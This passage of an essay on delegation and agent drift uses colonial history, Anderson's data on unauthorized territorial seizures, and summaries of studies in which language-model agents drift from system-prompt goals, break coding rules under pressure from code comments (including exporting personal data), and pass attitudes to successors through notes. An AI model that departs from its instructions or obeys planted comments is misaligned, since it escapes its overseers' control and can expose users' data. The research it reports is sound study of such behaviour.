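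Letting the agent choose within a single range isn't always best. In *Optimal delegation*, Alonso and Matouschek (2008) found conditions under which it is, which hold when the two sides' preferences are close enough. Ball and Gao report that in an earlier model by Melumad and Shibano, it is better to offer the agent just two options if his bias changes sharply with circumstances.

The best rules also change when the agent starts out ignorant and has to pay for scouts. With no information, the governor would send 600 men, which is the average need plus his bias. If he can always fall back on 600, he has less reason to scout. Ball and Gao show that the directors may gain by forbidding numbers around 600 as well as very high ones. The governor then has more reason to scout, because otherwise he must choose a garrison he thinks is too small or too large, and once he knows the facts he can usually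 find a permitted number that suits him.

For a range of scouting costs, the directors are therefore better off with a slightly biased governor than with an unbiased one. An unbiased governor would fall back on 500, the directors' best guess, so forbidding that number would hurt the directors too. When the governor already knows the facts, however, the directors want as little bias as possible.

All this requires the principal to keep her word. If the governor sends 600 men, the directors can work out that 500 would have been right for them. Once they start correcting his choices, he has a reason to disguise what he knows. Dessein found that keeping a right of veto usually makes the principal worse off unless the conflict of interest is extreme. A reputation for honoring the limits can help. Alonso and Matouschek (2004), in *Relational Delegation*, found that a cap is also best for a long-lived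 principal who deals with a series of short-lived agents, provided the agents' bias is small.

Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof (2026), in *Leveraging private information when interests diverge*, tested some of these predictions in a laboratory. Participants played managers and workers and earned points for the project they carried out. There were three possible projects, and only the worker knew which of four situations applied. In three of the situations, both players preferred the same project. In the fourth, the manager's favorite gave the manager 120 points and the worker 10, the worker's favorite gave the worker 120 and the manager 10, and a compromise gave each 80. Managers could rule out projects before they delegated.

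The managers gave less discretion when conflict was more likely, as the theory predicts. They allowed an average of 2.6 projects when the fourth situation, the one with a conflict, came up 25 percent of the time, 1.9 when it came up 40 percent of the time, and 1.7 when it came up 60 percent of the time. Under full delegation, workers in that situation chose their own favorite project in 75 to 87 percent of cases, even though this left the manager with 10 points.

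The workers' reports were more informative than expected. In the study's benchmark equilibrium, messages convey nothing at 60 percent conflict. In practice, workers mostly told the truth when interests agreed and lied mainly in the fourth situation. They admitted to being in that situation, or declined to comment, in only 2 to 12 percent of cases. Managers often chose to keep the decision and listen to the workers. The comparison between 0.031 and 0.010 may therefore underrate the value of reports from real people. But managers in the laboratory received messages at once, and the situation did not change before they acted.

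### Adding the reply time

None of these models includes a reply time. The following example adds one, and is an illustration and not a published result.

Suppose the governor reports the right number of soldiers honestly and the directors order exactly that number. The order arrives *T* months after he wrote. In the meantime the right number has wandered up and down at random, and each month adds *v* to the variance of the change. When the order arrives, its average squared error is *vT*. A governor with full discretion sees the current situation and is wrong only by his bias, so discretion is better when:

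*b*² < *vT*

If the right number typically moves by about 45 men in a month, *v* is 0.002. For a governor with a bias of 100 men, *b*² is 0.010, and the two arrangements do equally well when a reply takes five months. On these figures, he should decide for himself if a reply takes eight months and wait for orders if it takes four.

The condition also gives the largest bias worth tolerating, the square root of *vT*. This limit is 126 men when a reply takes eight months, 89 at four months, 45 at one month, and 8 at one day. Cutting the reply time to a quarter halves the limit. A governor may therefore lose his discretion when the mail gets faster, even if he is as competent and loyal as before. The telegraph, which *Inadvertent Expansion* credits with a profound effect on central control, changed how much bias principals could reasonably tolerate as well as what they could find out.

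The value of *v* depends on the decision. The best site for a fort hardly changes in a year, so even directors eight months away can choose it. Whether to chase a ship depends on where the ship is this afternoon. It makes more sense to divide authority by how fast the relevant facts change than by how important the decision is, although the risk of a serious, irreversible mistake is a reason to wait longer for instructions.

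Changes in what the directors want favor neither orders nor discretion. If a loan falls due and they suddenly need to save money, a letter explaining that takes as long to arrive as a letter ordering a smaller garrison. If they can put their wishes fully into words and the governor has almost no bias, they lose nothing by sending the explanation and letting him combine it with what he can see.

The example assumes an honest report, which favors the directors. If the governor reports strategically, their loss is *vT* plus the 0.031 from before, and he should have discretion even if letters arrive instantly. But the example also disadvantages the directors by ignoring that circumstances often return to normal. When they do, an old report does only limited harm, because the directors can ignore it and order 500 men, for an expected loss of 0.083. A governor with a bias above 289 men should therefore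 never have unlimited discretion, however slow the mail. The example also treats *b* as fixed, although an agent's values can change during a long posting.

Arve and Honryo studied a related problem in which the agent may be unable to reach the principal. The agent can conceal what he knows but cannot lie about it. If he reaches the principal and tells her the facts, she makes the decision. The more likely he is to reach her, the lower she should set the cap, because a lower cap gives him more reason to come forward when he needs an exception. With a bias of 100 men, the cap is 900 if the governor can never reach the directors, 859 if he can reach them half the time, and 684 if he can reach them nine times in ten. The model deals with the chance of getting through rather than the time a reply takes, but in both cases a strict limit does less harm when the agent can get an exception in time.

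They also found that a busy principal with two identical agents does best by always being available to one and never to the other, rather than dividing her attention equally. The first agent gets almost no discretion, and the second decides for himself up to the ordinary cap. Directors with one governor a week away and another eight months away would probably end up with a similar arrangement anyway.

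### When the principal does not know the agent's bias

Uncertainty about an agent's values raises the expected loss from giving him full discretion, even when the best guess about those values is reassuring. The directors in these examples know that the governor wants exactly 100 men too many. If they knew only that his bias was equally likely to be 0 or 200, the average would still be 100, but the expected loss from full discretion would double, from 0.010 to 0.020. In the delay example, the reply time at which the directors should give him discretion would also double, to ten months.

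In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Chari and colleagues (2026) make this uncertainty central to deciding when to delegate to an AI system. They object that the classical models assume the principal knows the agent's bias, which is unrealistic for AI. In their framework, the principal weighs three uncertain things: how accurate the agent's beliefs are, how closely its values match hers, and its reach, meaning the actions and opportunities open to it.

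Herrmann and colleagues distinguish being willing to delegate any decision at all from being willing to delegate decisions of a particular kind. The first is extremely demanding even if the agent shares the principal's values, because she must trust it totally. This means that whenever she learns that the agent expects something to be worth at least a certain amount, she must come to expect at least that much too. If their values may differ, Herrmann and colleagues prove under some further assumptions that she must also end up agreeing with the agent's preferences once she learns what it believes and wants. If an agent fails this test, there is some possible decision in which it will choose something worse for her than she would have chosen alone.

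Most principals need much less than this. Suppose a principal thinks there is a 50 percent chance of rain, and someone is going to offer her a bet on it. Her agent will put the chance at either 60 or 40 percent. She knows that it always rains when he says 60 and never when he says 40, so his estimates are far too cautious. She would disagree with him about some bets. If she heard him say 60 percent, she would risk 90 cents to win 10 on rain, while he would refuse. But he never does worse than she would without his estimate, so she should let him decide which bets on rain to take.

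In one of Herrmann and colleagues' examples of the tradeoff, a box contains −5, 3 or 8 with equal probability. Alice, the principal, would always open it, for an average gain of 2. Bob can rule out one of the wrong values before he decides, but he either overvalues the contents by 4 or undervalues them by 3, with equal probability. His choices would earn her an average of 1.92 across the twelve possible cases, slightly less than she would get by deciding for herself, so she should not delegate to him.

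Another example does not work as published. The box contains −$400, $25, $100 or $225, so Alice would leave it closed on her own. Bob, who is risk-averse, can again rule out one wrong value, and he charges a flat $50. His information is worth at most about $29 to Alice, because the box would be worth opening only if he ruled out the −$400. Herrmann and colleagues still conclude that she should hire him, because their score doesn't fully account for his fee. Bob would be worth hiring at $10, so the mistake affects the example but not the general argument.

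An agent's reach can matter more than its accuracy or values. In the last example, Alice and Bob have the same beliefs and aims, but she has access to three boxes and he has access to those and two better ones. Her boxes earn 0.67 on average and his earn 1.90, so she could pay him a fee and still gain. More reach can also make delegation worse, since an agent with more options has more ways to do harm. The captain at the harbor can start a war by mishandling a letter, which no clerk at head office could do with the same letter.

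The framework deals with single decisions and leaves out delay. It also requires the principal to estimate how likely various biases are, but the directors have little evidence on that until the governor has been at his post for some years.

### Permission to suspend an order

When the Spanish crown governed its American colonies, a reply could take more than a year. If an order made no sense on arrival, recognized practice allowed an official to declare "I obey but do not comply" (*obedezco pero no cumplo*), suspend the order, and write to Spain with his reasons.

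In the historian John Leddy Phelan's interpretation of the formula, the official obeyed in the sense that he accepted the king's authority. He did not comply because he assumed that a just king would not have given the order if he had known the facts, and he took responsibility for delaying it until the king knew them. The matter then went back to Spain, where the crown could confirm, change or drop the order. This gave the official a legitimate alternative to carrying out a harmful instruction or quietly ignoring it, and the crown learned that something was wrong.

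The formula let an official do less than his orders required, but not more. That would suit the captain at the harbor. He is biased toward landing, so if the directors' order to land has gone out of date, they lose little by letting him stay on his ship and write to them. The formula works badly for an agent biased toward inaction, because it gives him the discretion he will misuse.

Many colonial officials were in that position. In 1542 Charles V issued the New Laws, which were meant to protect Indians from the settlers who held rights to their labor and tribute. One provision barred the settlers from passing those rights to their heirs. After settlers in Mexico protested, the royal inspector Francisco Tello de Sandoval suspended the most disputed provisions, and the settlers sent representatives to Spain. Charles withdrew the ban on inheritance in 1545. The Indians whom the law protected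 had far less chance to make their case.

In Peru, the viceroy Blasco Núñez Vela insisted on enforcing the same laws, and the settlers rebelled and killed him in 1546. Tello de Sandoval may have been right that enforcement would have lost the king a colony. But an official who merely sided with the settlers would have suspended the same provisions and given the same reasons. Each appeal also gave the settlers another year or so of the income that the law was supposed to end.

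## How an agent's own values change

In the garrison calculations, the governor's bias was fixed, so he wanted the same 100 extra soldiers in his tenth year as in his first. With value drift, his bias grows after his appointment. The directors can't observe what he wants, so they have to infer drift from his conduct, which can also change for other reasons.

### Cases that look like drift

One test of whether an agent's values have changed is to ask what he would have done on the day of his appointment with the knowledge and means he has now. If he would have acted as he does now, his values haven't changed. Nobody can observe the answer directly, but asking the question does resolve some hard cases.

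If a captain always wanted the harbor but lacked the ships to seize it, his values haven't drifted, because he would have seized it on his first day if he'd had the ships. A shorter posting would have stopped him only if it had ended before the ships arrived.

A captain may also change his mind because he learns something. Suppose he recommends a landing he used to oppose after finding letters in which the local king promises the harbor to a rival company. If the directors would also recommend it after reading the letters, they and the captain still want the same thing. The directors could ask whether he would still recommend the landing if the letters turned out to be forgeries, since a yes would mean the letters weren't his reason. Most experiences are harder to judge because they change both what he knows and what he wants. A raid that kills his friends teaches him that raids are dangerous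 and also makes him hate the raiders.

A distant post can come to serve different aims even if no agent's values change, because a successor who grew up nearby may never have shared the directors' aims. At least two governors-general of the Dutch East India Company came from Asia. Willem van Outhoorn, who took office in 1691, was born in Ambon, in what is now Indonesia. He studied law at Leiden, returned to Asia in 1659 and never left again. Dirck van Cloon, who took office in 1732, came from Batavia (now Jakarta) and also had a law degree from Leiden. Their origins don't prove that either man disagreed with the directors. But directors who compare each appointee only with his predecessor could accept a series of small changes that they would have rejected all at once.

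Finally, the principal's aim may change while the agent stays loyal to the old one. In 1974 Hiroo Onoda still held the aim his commander had given him in 1944. After the Dutch state took over the company's possessions, it sent out commissioners-general with a program of reforms, and a faction of long-time residents known as the *oudgasten*, or "old hands", opposed them. Some were presumably protecting their incomes, but an official who went on governing as the company had taught him would have ended up on the same side. This gap can harm the principal as much as drift would, but the first remedy is to tell the agent about the new aim in a form he will believe.

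### The Dutch East India Company

The sociologist Julia Adams studied the officials of the Dutch East India Company in *Principals and Agents, Colonialists and Company Men* (1996). In an earlier article, *Trading States, Trading Places* (1994), she describes the company as a semi-sovereign body dominated by merchants and created by a state that merchants also controlled. Its directors in the Netherlands forbade officials to trade in Asia on their own account because they wanted to protect the company's monopoly. They also sent relatives and clients to Asia to live well at the company's expense.

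The directors learned about Asia mostly from letters, and in the eighteenth century the fleet that carried these letters home from Batavia took an average of 237 days. Even after they arrived, the letters could be useless. In 1738 the directors complained that they had only skimmed the papers from Persia because the writer, Koenad, had terrible handwriting and filled them with irrelevant details. They wondered whether he was doing this to hide something, but they couldn't tell from Amsterdam.

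Private income gave officials interests that differed from the company's. According to *A Colonial Tragedy*, a history of the Dutch in the East Indies, nobody could make a decent living on the company's salaries, and officials at all levels enriched themselves. Inspectors usually ignored this in return for a small tip. Nicolaus de Graaff, a ship's surgeon, wrote that even severe corporal punishment could not end the illegal trade. The magazine Indonesia Expat gives the governor-general's salary in the early eighteenth century as about 14,000 guilders a year, and reports that Joan van Hoorn went home after five years in the office with 10 million. That is more than 140 times his salary for those years, although the fortune may include money he had before he took office.

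An official who carried home one chest of porcelain was adding to his wages. Once most of his income came from private cargo, he benefited from lax inspectors and from shipping routes that suited his own goods, and he may have come to see the ban on private trade as unreasonable. But a man who sailed to Asia to get rich, as many did, already had this bias and only found a way to act on it. The company had also decided that strict control cost more than letting its servants make some money of their own, and it permitted certain kinds of private trade, so some of what looks like decay was closer to an unwritten part of the officials' pay.

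Long residence also creates friendships, marriages and debts, and an official has to live among the people his orders would harm. These ties don't always work against the company. In *Agents with Principles* (2017), Wezel and Ruef analyze the personnel records of more than half a million of the company's seafarers. When the company kept private trade subordinate to its chain of command, monitoring reduced desertion. When it gave private trade priority, social bonds did more to prevent desertion. But desertion is a crude measure of loyalty, because an official who is growing rich at the company's expense has a strong reason to stay.

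A group's values can change even if no member's do, because members with certain values may leave sooner than others. Suppose a hundred clerks arrive, half of them strict about the rules and half lax. Each year, 20 percent of the remaining strict clerks go home, discouraged by the pay, but only 10 percent of the lax ones do. After ten years, about 5 strict clerks and 17 lax ones are left, so the lax share has risen from half to about three quarters without any clerk changing his mind.

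If the survivors then choose the next officials, the change outlasts them. When a governor-general died, the council in Batavia picked a replacement and sent the name to the directors for confirmation. In November 1713 it chose Christoffel van Swoll by a slim majority, and the directors confirmed him in 1715, after he had governed for more than a year. Van Swoll was known for his honesty, so local choice didn't always produce a corrupt governor. But between 1780 and 1807, a clique around the families of governors-general Alting, Van Overstraten and Siberg held power in Batavia.

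These mechanisms can explain why the company lost control of its officials even if few of them changed their values. To show drift in the strict sense, a historian would need to compare the same official's choices early and late in his career, at times when he had similar information and opportunities to cheat. Trade figures and the size of officials' fortunes don't allow that comparison.

### Rotation and the length of a posting

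Diplomats call a similar problem "going native". After years in one capital, an ambassador may start to argue his hosts' case to his own government. Foreign ministries usually address this by moving each diplomat to another country every few years. They also rotate people to share out dangerous or unpleasant posts, so the practice doesn't prove that going native is common. The accusation can also be unfair, because an ambassador who warns that a policy will fail may simply know more about the country than his minister.

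Merchants could use movement in the same way. *Impact of different belief facets on agents' decision* (2020), which simulates two historical trading societies on a computer, notes that the Armenian merchants of New Julfa, in Persia, kept their agents moving between markets as far apart as Tibet and Marseille. The English East India Company instead housed its agents in settlements in India, where they could form a community with its own norms of friendship.

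The drawback of moving people is that a newcomer doesn't know the coast, the language or whom to trust. A simple calculation shows how to weigh this drawback against drift, though it is an illustration and not a published result.

Suppose a new governor arrives with no bias, and his bias then grows by *c* each year. After *t* years it is *ct*, and as in the garrison example, the yearly loss is its square, *c*²*t*². Over a posting of *L* years these losses add up to *c*²*L*³/3. Breaking in each newcomer costs *K* once. The average loss per year is therefore:

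*K*/*L* + *c*²*L*²/3

The first term falls as postings get longer and the second rises. The total is smallest when:

*L* = ∛(3*K* / 2*c*²)

If the governor's bias grows by 20 men a year, *c* is 0.02 in the units used earlier, where 1 means a thousand soldiers. With *K* equal to 1/30, which is the loss from one year in which his orders are off by about 180 men, the best posting lasts five years.

| Years in post | Yearly loss from breaking in | Yearly loss from drift | Total |
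|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0167 | 0.0005 | 0.0172 |
| 3 | 0.0111 | 0.0012 | 0.0123 |
| 5 | 0.0067 | 0.0033 | 0.0100 |
| 8 | 0.0042 | 0.0085 | 0.0127 |
| 12 | 0.0028 | 0.0192 | 0.0220 |

The exact length isn't critical, since a posting of three or eight years instead of five would raise the loss by only about a quarter. The estimates of *c* and *K* don't have to be precise either. If drift were twice as fast, the best length would fall to about three years, and if the loss from breaking in were twice as large, the best length would rise to a little over six.

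The assumption that bias keeps growing matters more. If the governor's bias stopped growing at 80 men after four years, the directors would do best never to replace him, because his bias would get no worse and each successor would have to learn the job again. In general, rotation is worthwhile in this model only if drift continues past the best length of posting. The calculation also ignores anything a governor learns after the first year, which would favor longer postings.

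A governor who knows he has a fixed term of five years may hurry to make his fortune, and he won't have to live with the quarrels he leaves behind. The model also assumes that each successor arrives unbiased. If the council in Batavia picks him, or if he depends on clerks and merchants who never leave, the directors will pay *K* every five years without removing the bias. Rotating only the governor could even shift power to the permanent staff, since they would always know more than he does.

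### Goal drift in language models

Researchers can give an AI agent a goal, keep its instructions fixed and record every later choice, which no historian can do for a governor. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025), Arike, Donoway and colleagues had four models act as portfolio managers at a fictional investment firm. The system prompt, the instructions given to a model at the start, set a goal such as minimizing the carbon emissions of the companies in the portfolio. Each stock suited either that goal or the competing goal of maximizing profit, so the researchers could measure drift from what the models bought. A score of 0 means that a model put at least as much of its budget into stocks that suited its assigned goal as it did in an undisturbed run, and 1 is the maximum drift.

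For thirty rounds of trading, the models read client complaints and news reports that favored the competing goal, but nobody told the models to adopt it. With a plain statement of the assigned goal, the final scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 when that goal was profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 when it was low emissions. A more emphatic prompt, which described the assigned goal as the model's "one and only goal", nearly eliminated the drift.

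Emphasis helped less when the models had to change course. In another experiment, the system prompt told them to pursue profit temporarily, as a step toward reducing emissions, and then return to the main goal. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 rounds of the temporary goal. Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed no drift in its purchases in 240 runs. But when the temporary phase lasted 64 rounds and clients then pressed for profit, it failed to sell many of the stocks it already held and scored 0.72 on a separate measure of inaction. The other models also drifted more by failing to sell stocks they already held than by buying the wrong ones.

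Arike and colleagues looked for the cause of drift by altering the context, the record of the session that a model reads before it acts. When they replaced the temporary phase with one meaningless word, repeated to the same length, the models mostly drifted much less, so distance from the original instruction was not the main problem. When they replaced the model's earlier actions with random text, drift increased with the number of such examples, as it would if the model were imitating its own past conduct. The researchers call this evidence suggestive because most of the correlations were not statistically significant. In a version without pressure from clients, they erased the context but kept the portfolio, and longer temporary phases no longer produced more drift.

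### Taking over a drifted record

*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the trading test in March 2026 with newer models and a more explicit prompt. GPT-4o mini drifted again. GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.1, Qwen3-235B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no drift beyond minor fluctuations over thirty rounds of pressure.

The newer models did worse when they took over from a model that had already drifted. The researchers gave each one the record of a run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted for thirty rounds, and had it continue for ten more with the original system prompt still in place. Qwen3 and the standard version of Gemini generally moved further from the assigned goal. The versions of Gemini and Claude that reason at length before answering usually identified the right goal but struggled to act on it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the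 assigned goal. Because every model inherited the same run, the experiment doesn't show how often a typical drifted record would mislead them.

Some of the failure came from unclear instructions about what the predecessor had left behind. Under a weaker prompt, GPT-5-mini also failed to return fully to the goal, but it consistently returned fully once the prompt explained that the available budget included stocks already in the portfolio. A new governor with the directors' original letter might likewise need to know whether it obliges him to undo his predecessor's treaties.

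In another test, Menon and colleagues had each model pursue profit for fifteen rounds, then rewrote the system prompt to require low emissions, as a principal might after changing her mind. The standard versions of Qwen3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit, while the GPT and Gemini models switched immediately. The models that didn't switch may not have noticed the new instruction, because the researchers edited the original one without announcing the change.

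A simple test of obedience did not predict which models would resist drift, so it could be a poor way to choose an agent for a long task. When the system prompt and the user gave contradictory goals, Qwen3 followed the system prompt more reliably than any other model except the two from OpenAI, yet it readily inherited drift. The Gemini models usually sided with the user but switched goals reliably when the prompt changed.

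Results also depended on the task. In a simulated emergency room, the models were told to rank insured patients ahead of uninsured ones, under pressure from hospital administrators and patient deaths to rank by medical need instead. After inheriting GPT-4o mini's record, most successors fully returned to following the instruction, and only Qwen3 still departed from it noticeably. The sorting task was simpler than managing a portfolio, which may explain the difference. "Drift" in these studies means departure from an instruction, even when, as here, many people would want the model to put the sickest patients first.

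### Drift toward trained values

Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, found that departures of this kind are more likely in one direction than the other. In this study, also from March 2026, the researchers gave GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1 twelve programming requests per run and a rule in the system prompt. One rule put speed first and told the models to reuse a saved login for sensitive operations instead of checking it again, while comments in the code argued that this was unsafe. In the reverse version, the rule required the check and the comments argued for speed. The researchers ran every version ten times.

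GPT-5 mini followed the speed rule at first, but by the ninth request it broke the rule in every run. It did not drift comparably from the security rule. When the system prompt required it to export user records with names and other personal details intact, it complied as long as nobody objected, but broke the rule almost every time when comments appealed to privacy. Claude Haiku 4.5 also drifted toward privacy under pressure. Grok drifted away from privacy, exporting raw personal data against its instructions after comments argued that the data would be more useful.

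Most of this looks more like the captain whose values always differed than the one whose values changed. Training had already given GPT-5 mini a preference for security and privacy, and the comments gave it a reason to act on that preference. But some of the comments were notices that outside auditors had found a critical problem and that raw exports must stop immediately. An employee who read such a notice might reasonably conclude that his employer had withdrawn the earlier rule. That inference can't fully explain the results, because the models gave in more readily to appeals for security than to appeals against it. However, a notice to reduce security may be less believable.

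The codebases were small, the choices were artificial and the values all related to safety, so the study doesn't show whether models drift in the same way when choosing between, say, readable code and fast code. It also suggests that an attacker who can add comments to a project could make an agent ignore its instructions by inventing a security concern.

### Notes to a successor

Many AI agents keep notes for later sessions because a new session otherwise starts with no memory of earlier ones. *Does overwork make agents Marxist?* (2026), a blog post, describes an experiment on whether attitudes can spread through such notes. In 3,680 sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro played "Worker C" on a team that summarized technical documents. In half the sessions, the manager quickly accepted the work. In the rest, the manager sent adequate work back five or six times without saying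 what was wrong. The experiment also varied the pay, the manager's tone and the threat of replacement.

Afterwards each agent answered a survey on a seven-point scale. Repetitive work made the agents question the legitimacy of the system they lived under a little more, by about 2 to 5 percent on average. Neither pay nor rude treatment made much difference. In a smaller follow-up, agents wrote notes for future instances of themselves, and new agents read the notes before doing the easy version of the job. On average, agents who read notes from overworked predecessors also expressed more critical attitudes, even though the notes rarely mentioned politics.

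The blog post calls the follow-up preliminary. The experimenters asked for the notes directly, some agents seemed to know they were in a study, and a model may answer a survey in a role that fits the story it has just read. The experiment also didn't test whether the agents' work changed. Still, an operator who starts a fresh session to get rid of drift should check what the old agent left for the new one.

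### Changed values or changed behavior

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that an artificial agent "has no interests of its own", so the remaining dangers come from incomplete instructions and from information the principal never sees. The coding results are hard to reconcile with this. An agent that gives up a rule for the sake of security, but keeps its rules when the comments contain arguments against security, is biased in the same sense as the governor, whether or not it has interests.

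It is less clear whether that bias can drift. A model's parameters, the numbers set in training that determine how it responds to any text, stayed fixed in all of these experiments. If a model at round 1 had read the full record it had at round 30, it would have acted as it did at round 30, apart from random variation, because it would have been the same model reading the same words. By the test applied to the captain, then, a model with fixed parameters can change its behavior but never its values.

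The record contains past conduct as well as facts, so that answer is too simple. A stock price is information, but GPT-4o mini's earlier mistakes give its successor no reason to repeat them. If the successor repeats them anyway, the record is acting like a person's habit. A principal who deploys the model with its record gets an agent whose aims stay changed for as long as the record lasts.

Arike and colleagues avoid the question by studying behavior and making no claims about what happens inside the model. In the tests with a temporary goal, however, they did ask the models to state their goals at the end of each run. GPT-4o mini usually named a mixture of the two goals or, when clients had also pressed it, sometimes the competing goal alone. In the takeover test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually identified the right goal but pursued it badly, which looks less like a changed aim. But a model may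 also be imitating the record when it describes its goal, so its answer can't establish whether its aim changed. These researchers also didn't test whether goals acquired in training drift in the same way as goals from a prompt.

The principal's main concern is whether the change can be undone. Clearing the record removes whatever the agent picked up during the session, which no foreign ministry can do for an ambassador. In the rotation formula, *K* then includes only the effort of giving the agent back the facts it still needs, so the principal can replace the agent often. But if a developer trains the next model on the records of agents that have drifted, the parameters change too, and the new agent may have the same bias from the start.

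## Unauthorized action that the center accepts afterwards

An agent who disagrees with his principal can act openly without authority and report the finished job if he expects the principal to accept the result. A principal ratifies an action when it accepts afterwards something it never authorized. For example, if a captain makes a landing that his company's directors had forbidden, they ratify it by writing back that the company will keep the harbor.

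The political scientist Nicholas Anderson studied how often great powers gained territory this way. *Push and Pull on the Periphery* (Anderson, 2022) and his later book, *Inadvertent Expansion*, describe a two-step process. First, someone at the edge of a state or empire, such as an army officer, colonial official, trader or explorer, takes land without permission or against orders. Then the leaders in the capital find out and decide whether to keep it.

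### Why governments keep what they never ordered

The first step is likely when leaders have little control over an agent who sees the frontier as more urgent than they do. By the second step, he has changed their decision in three ways.

The agent has already spent the money and lost the lives that the conquest required, so the leaders would recover neither by withdrawing. Political rivals, senior officers and the public also tend to side with their countrymen, whoever started the fight. When Cecil Rhodes set out to take what became Rhodesia in 1890, he recruited young men from influential families so that London would feel pressure to help them if they got into trouble. Finally, withdrawal can look like a defeat. Leaders may fear that it will encourage resistance in their other colonies, even if they would have lost no prestige by staying away in the first place.

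Some invented numbers show how much this can matter. Suppose the harbor is worth 100 to the company, taking it costs 60, and governing it costs 70. The directors would never order the landing, because they would lose 30. Once the captain has spent the 60, however, keeping the harbor earns them 30 from then on, while giving it back causes political trouble that costs them, say, 20. Let *V* be the value of the place, *A* the cost of acquiring it, *G* the cost of governing it, *H* the cost of giving it back, and *R* the expected cost of foreign retaliation. The leaders should then:

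order the seizure beforehand if *V* > *A* + *G* + *R*

keep the territory afterwards if *V* + *H* > *G* + *R*

If there is no risk of retaliation, the directors would order the seizure only of a harbor worth more than 130, but would keep one already seized if it is worth more than 50. They end up with a harbor worth between 50 and 130 only if the captain disobeys and seizes it. This can happen even if the directors reason correctly about money already spent, although Anderson suggests that leaders also dislike withdrawing because it seems like a waste.

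He considers foreign retaliation, which he calls geopolitical risk, the most important factor in the second step. It includes economic isolation, war with a regional power, and a serious clash with another great power. If retaliation would cost the company 60, the company would lose 30 by keeping the harbor and only 20 by giving it back, so the directors would return it. Governments accept such risks in wars they plan themselves, but in those wars they can choose the time and place and prepare for the consequences, which they can't do when a conquest takes them by surprise.

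### How one acceptance encourages the next seizure

The directors lose 30 altogether if they keep the harbor and 80 if they give it back. If the captain believed they would give it back, he would stay on his ship and they would lose nothing. But he can work out that they would lose 50 more by giving it back than by keeping it, so he has little reason to believe a threat to give it back. Directors who employ many captains have a better reason to carry out the threat, since giving back one harbor leaves them better off overall if it prevents two similar landings.

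Suppose ratification would bring the captain a promotion worth three times what he would lose if the directors disowned him. He would then expect to gain, on average, by landing if he thought the chance of ratification was better than one in four. Each ratification he hears about will raise his estimate of that chance. *Inadvertent Expansion* argues that such expectations contribute to moral hazard on the frontier.

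The directors could keep the harbor and still punish him, which would remove much of his incentive. But in practice, the public support that makes it hard to return a conquest also protects the man who made it, and governments have often rewarded such men.

The Russian officer Mikhail Cherniaev received several such rewards in Central Asia. In 1863, as a lieutenant colonel on a reconnaissance mission, he had instructions to use arms only in extreme necessity. After coming under fire at the town of Suzaq, he bombarded it until it surrendered. The governor-general of Orenburg was shocked, but the government in Saint Petersburg praised the result. The next year, Cherniaev took another town on orders and became a major general. He then told the general staff that he would conquer the city of Chimkent "on my own responsibility", and did so in September 1864. The war minister, Dmitry Miliutin,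 asked who could guarantee that Cherniaev would not take Tashkent next. Czar Alexander II called the conquest "a glorious affair" and decorated him.

Within days of taking Chimkent, Cherniaev marched on Tashkent. The attack failed, with sixteen dead and sixty-two wounded, and the czar regretted a "useless assault" with so many casualties. In February 1865 Miliutin sent word that Cherniaev should undertake nothing without specific orders. Cherniaev set out again in April and took the city in June, and Russia formally annexed it in August 1866.

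The sequence fits the theory, but Cherniaev's decoration for Chimkent could not have encouraged his first attack on Tashkent. Messages took at least a month to reach the front, so he could not yet have known about it. At most, the praise for Suzaq and his promotion had encouraged him, and he may not have needed encouragement, because he had argued for expansion since the late 1850s. *Inadvertent Expansion* adds that the government already had long-term plans to acquire Chimkent, so his disobedience there was mainly about timing.

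### How common unauthorized seizures were

Anderson collected 258 cases of territorial expansion by great powers between 1816 and 2014. He counted only successful, coercive acquisitions of foreign land that the great power meant to keep, and only if somebody already lived there or claimed it. For each case, he looked for who had ordered it. He classed a seizure as unauthorized if one primary source or at least two secondary sources showed that no leader in the capital had ordered or approved it in advance.

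Of the 251 cases he could classify, 55, or 22 percent, were unauthorized. Britain had 20, France 19, Russia 7, Germany and Japan 4 each, and the United States 1. The earliest was in 1818 and the last in 1932.

The theory predicts fewer unauthorized seizures where leaders had better control and where the risk was higher. Anderson measured control by whether the territory had a station on the global telegraph network when it changed hands. He classed a seizure as risky if, for example, the land bordered a great power, or if it belonged to another great power, a great power's ally, or a strong regional state such as Mexico or the Ottoman Empire.

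| Circumstances | Share unauthorized | Difference | Difference with controls | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No telegraph station / telegraph station | 38% / 8% | 30 points | 23 points | 9 to 38 points |
| Low risk / high risk | 32% / 9% | 23 points | 14 points | 3 to 25 points |

The controls are the year, the distance from the capital, whether the seizure was part of a wider war, whether it was by conquest or diplomacy, and the great power's institutions, form of government and relative strength. Both ranges in the last column are wide. They are calculated from the standard errors in the book.

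The telegraph result held up in all of Anderson's further checks. The risk result was no longer statistically significant when he controlled for whether the territory was in sub-Saharan Africa, where 24 of the 55 unauthorized seizures took place. His measure of risk is also crude. Six of the 55 seizures were captures of German colonies between 1914 and 1916, which should count as risky under his measure because the land belonged to a great power. But Britain, France and Japan were already at war with Germany, so keeping these colonies added little danger.

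### What the data leave out

The largest gap in the data is that they include only successful expansion. If an officer planted a flag and his government quietly told him to take it down, few historians would have noticed. The figures therefore show how many completed acquisitions began without orders, but not how often agents attempted unauthorized expansion or how often governments rejected it.

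This makes the telegraph result harder to interpret. Anderson's percentages imply that 45 of the 120 acquisitions without a telegraph station were unauthorized, compared with 10 of the 131 with one. Officers within reach of a telegraph may have rarely disobeyed, but the data would look the same if they had seized land without orders fifty times and their governments had immediately reversed forty of those seizures. In that case, the telegraph would have helped governments reverse unauthorized seizures but not prevent them.

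If an officer had telegraphed for permission and received it, the same troops would have taken the same territory, but the conquest would count as authorized in the data. So a lower share of unauthorized seizures doesn't mean agents on the frontier had less influence over policy.

Figures that include failures would help. *Inadvertent Expansion* cites an estimate by Dan Altman and Melissa Lee that about one in five attempts at conquest since 1950 may have involved armed forces acting without civilian orders. This is close to Anderson's 22 percent, but their cases are later and include many smaller states, so the similarity could be a coincidence.

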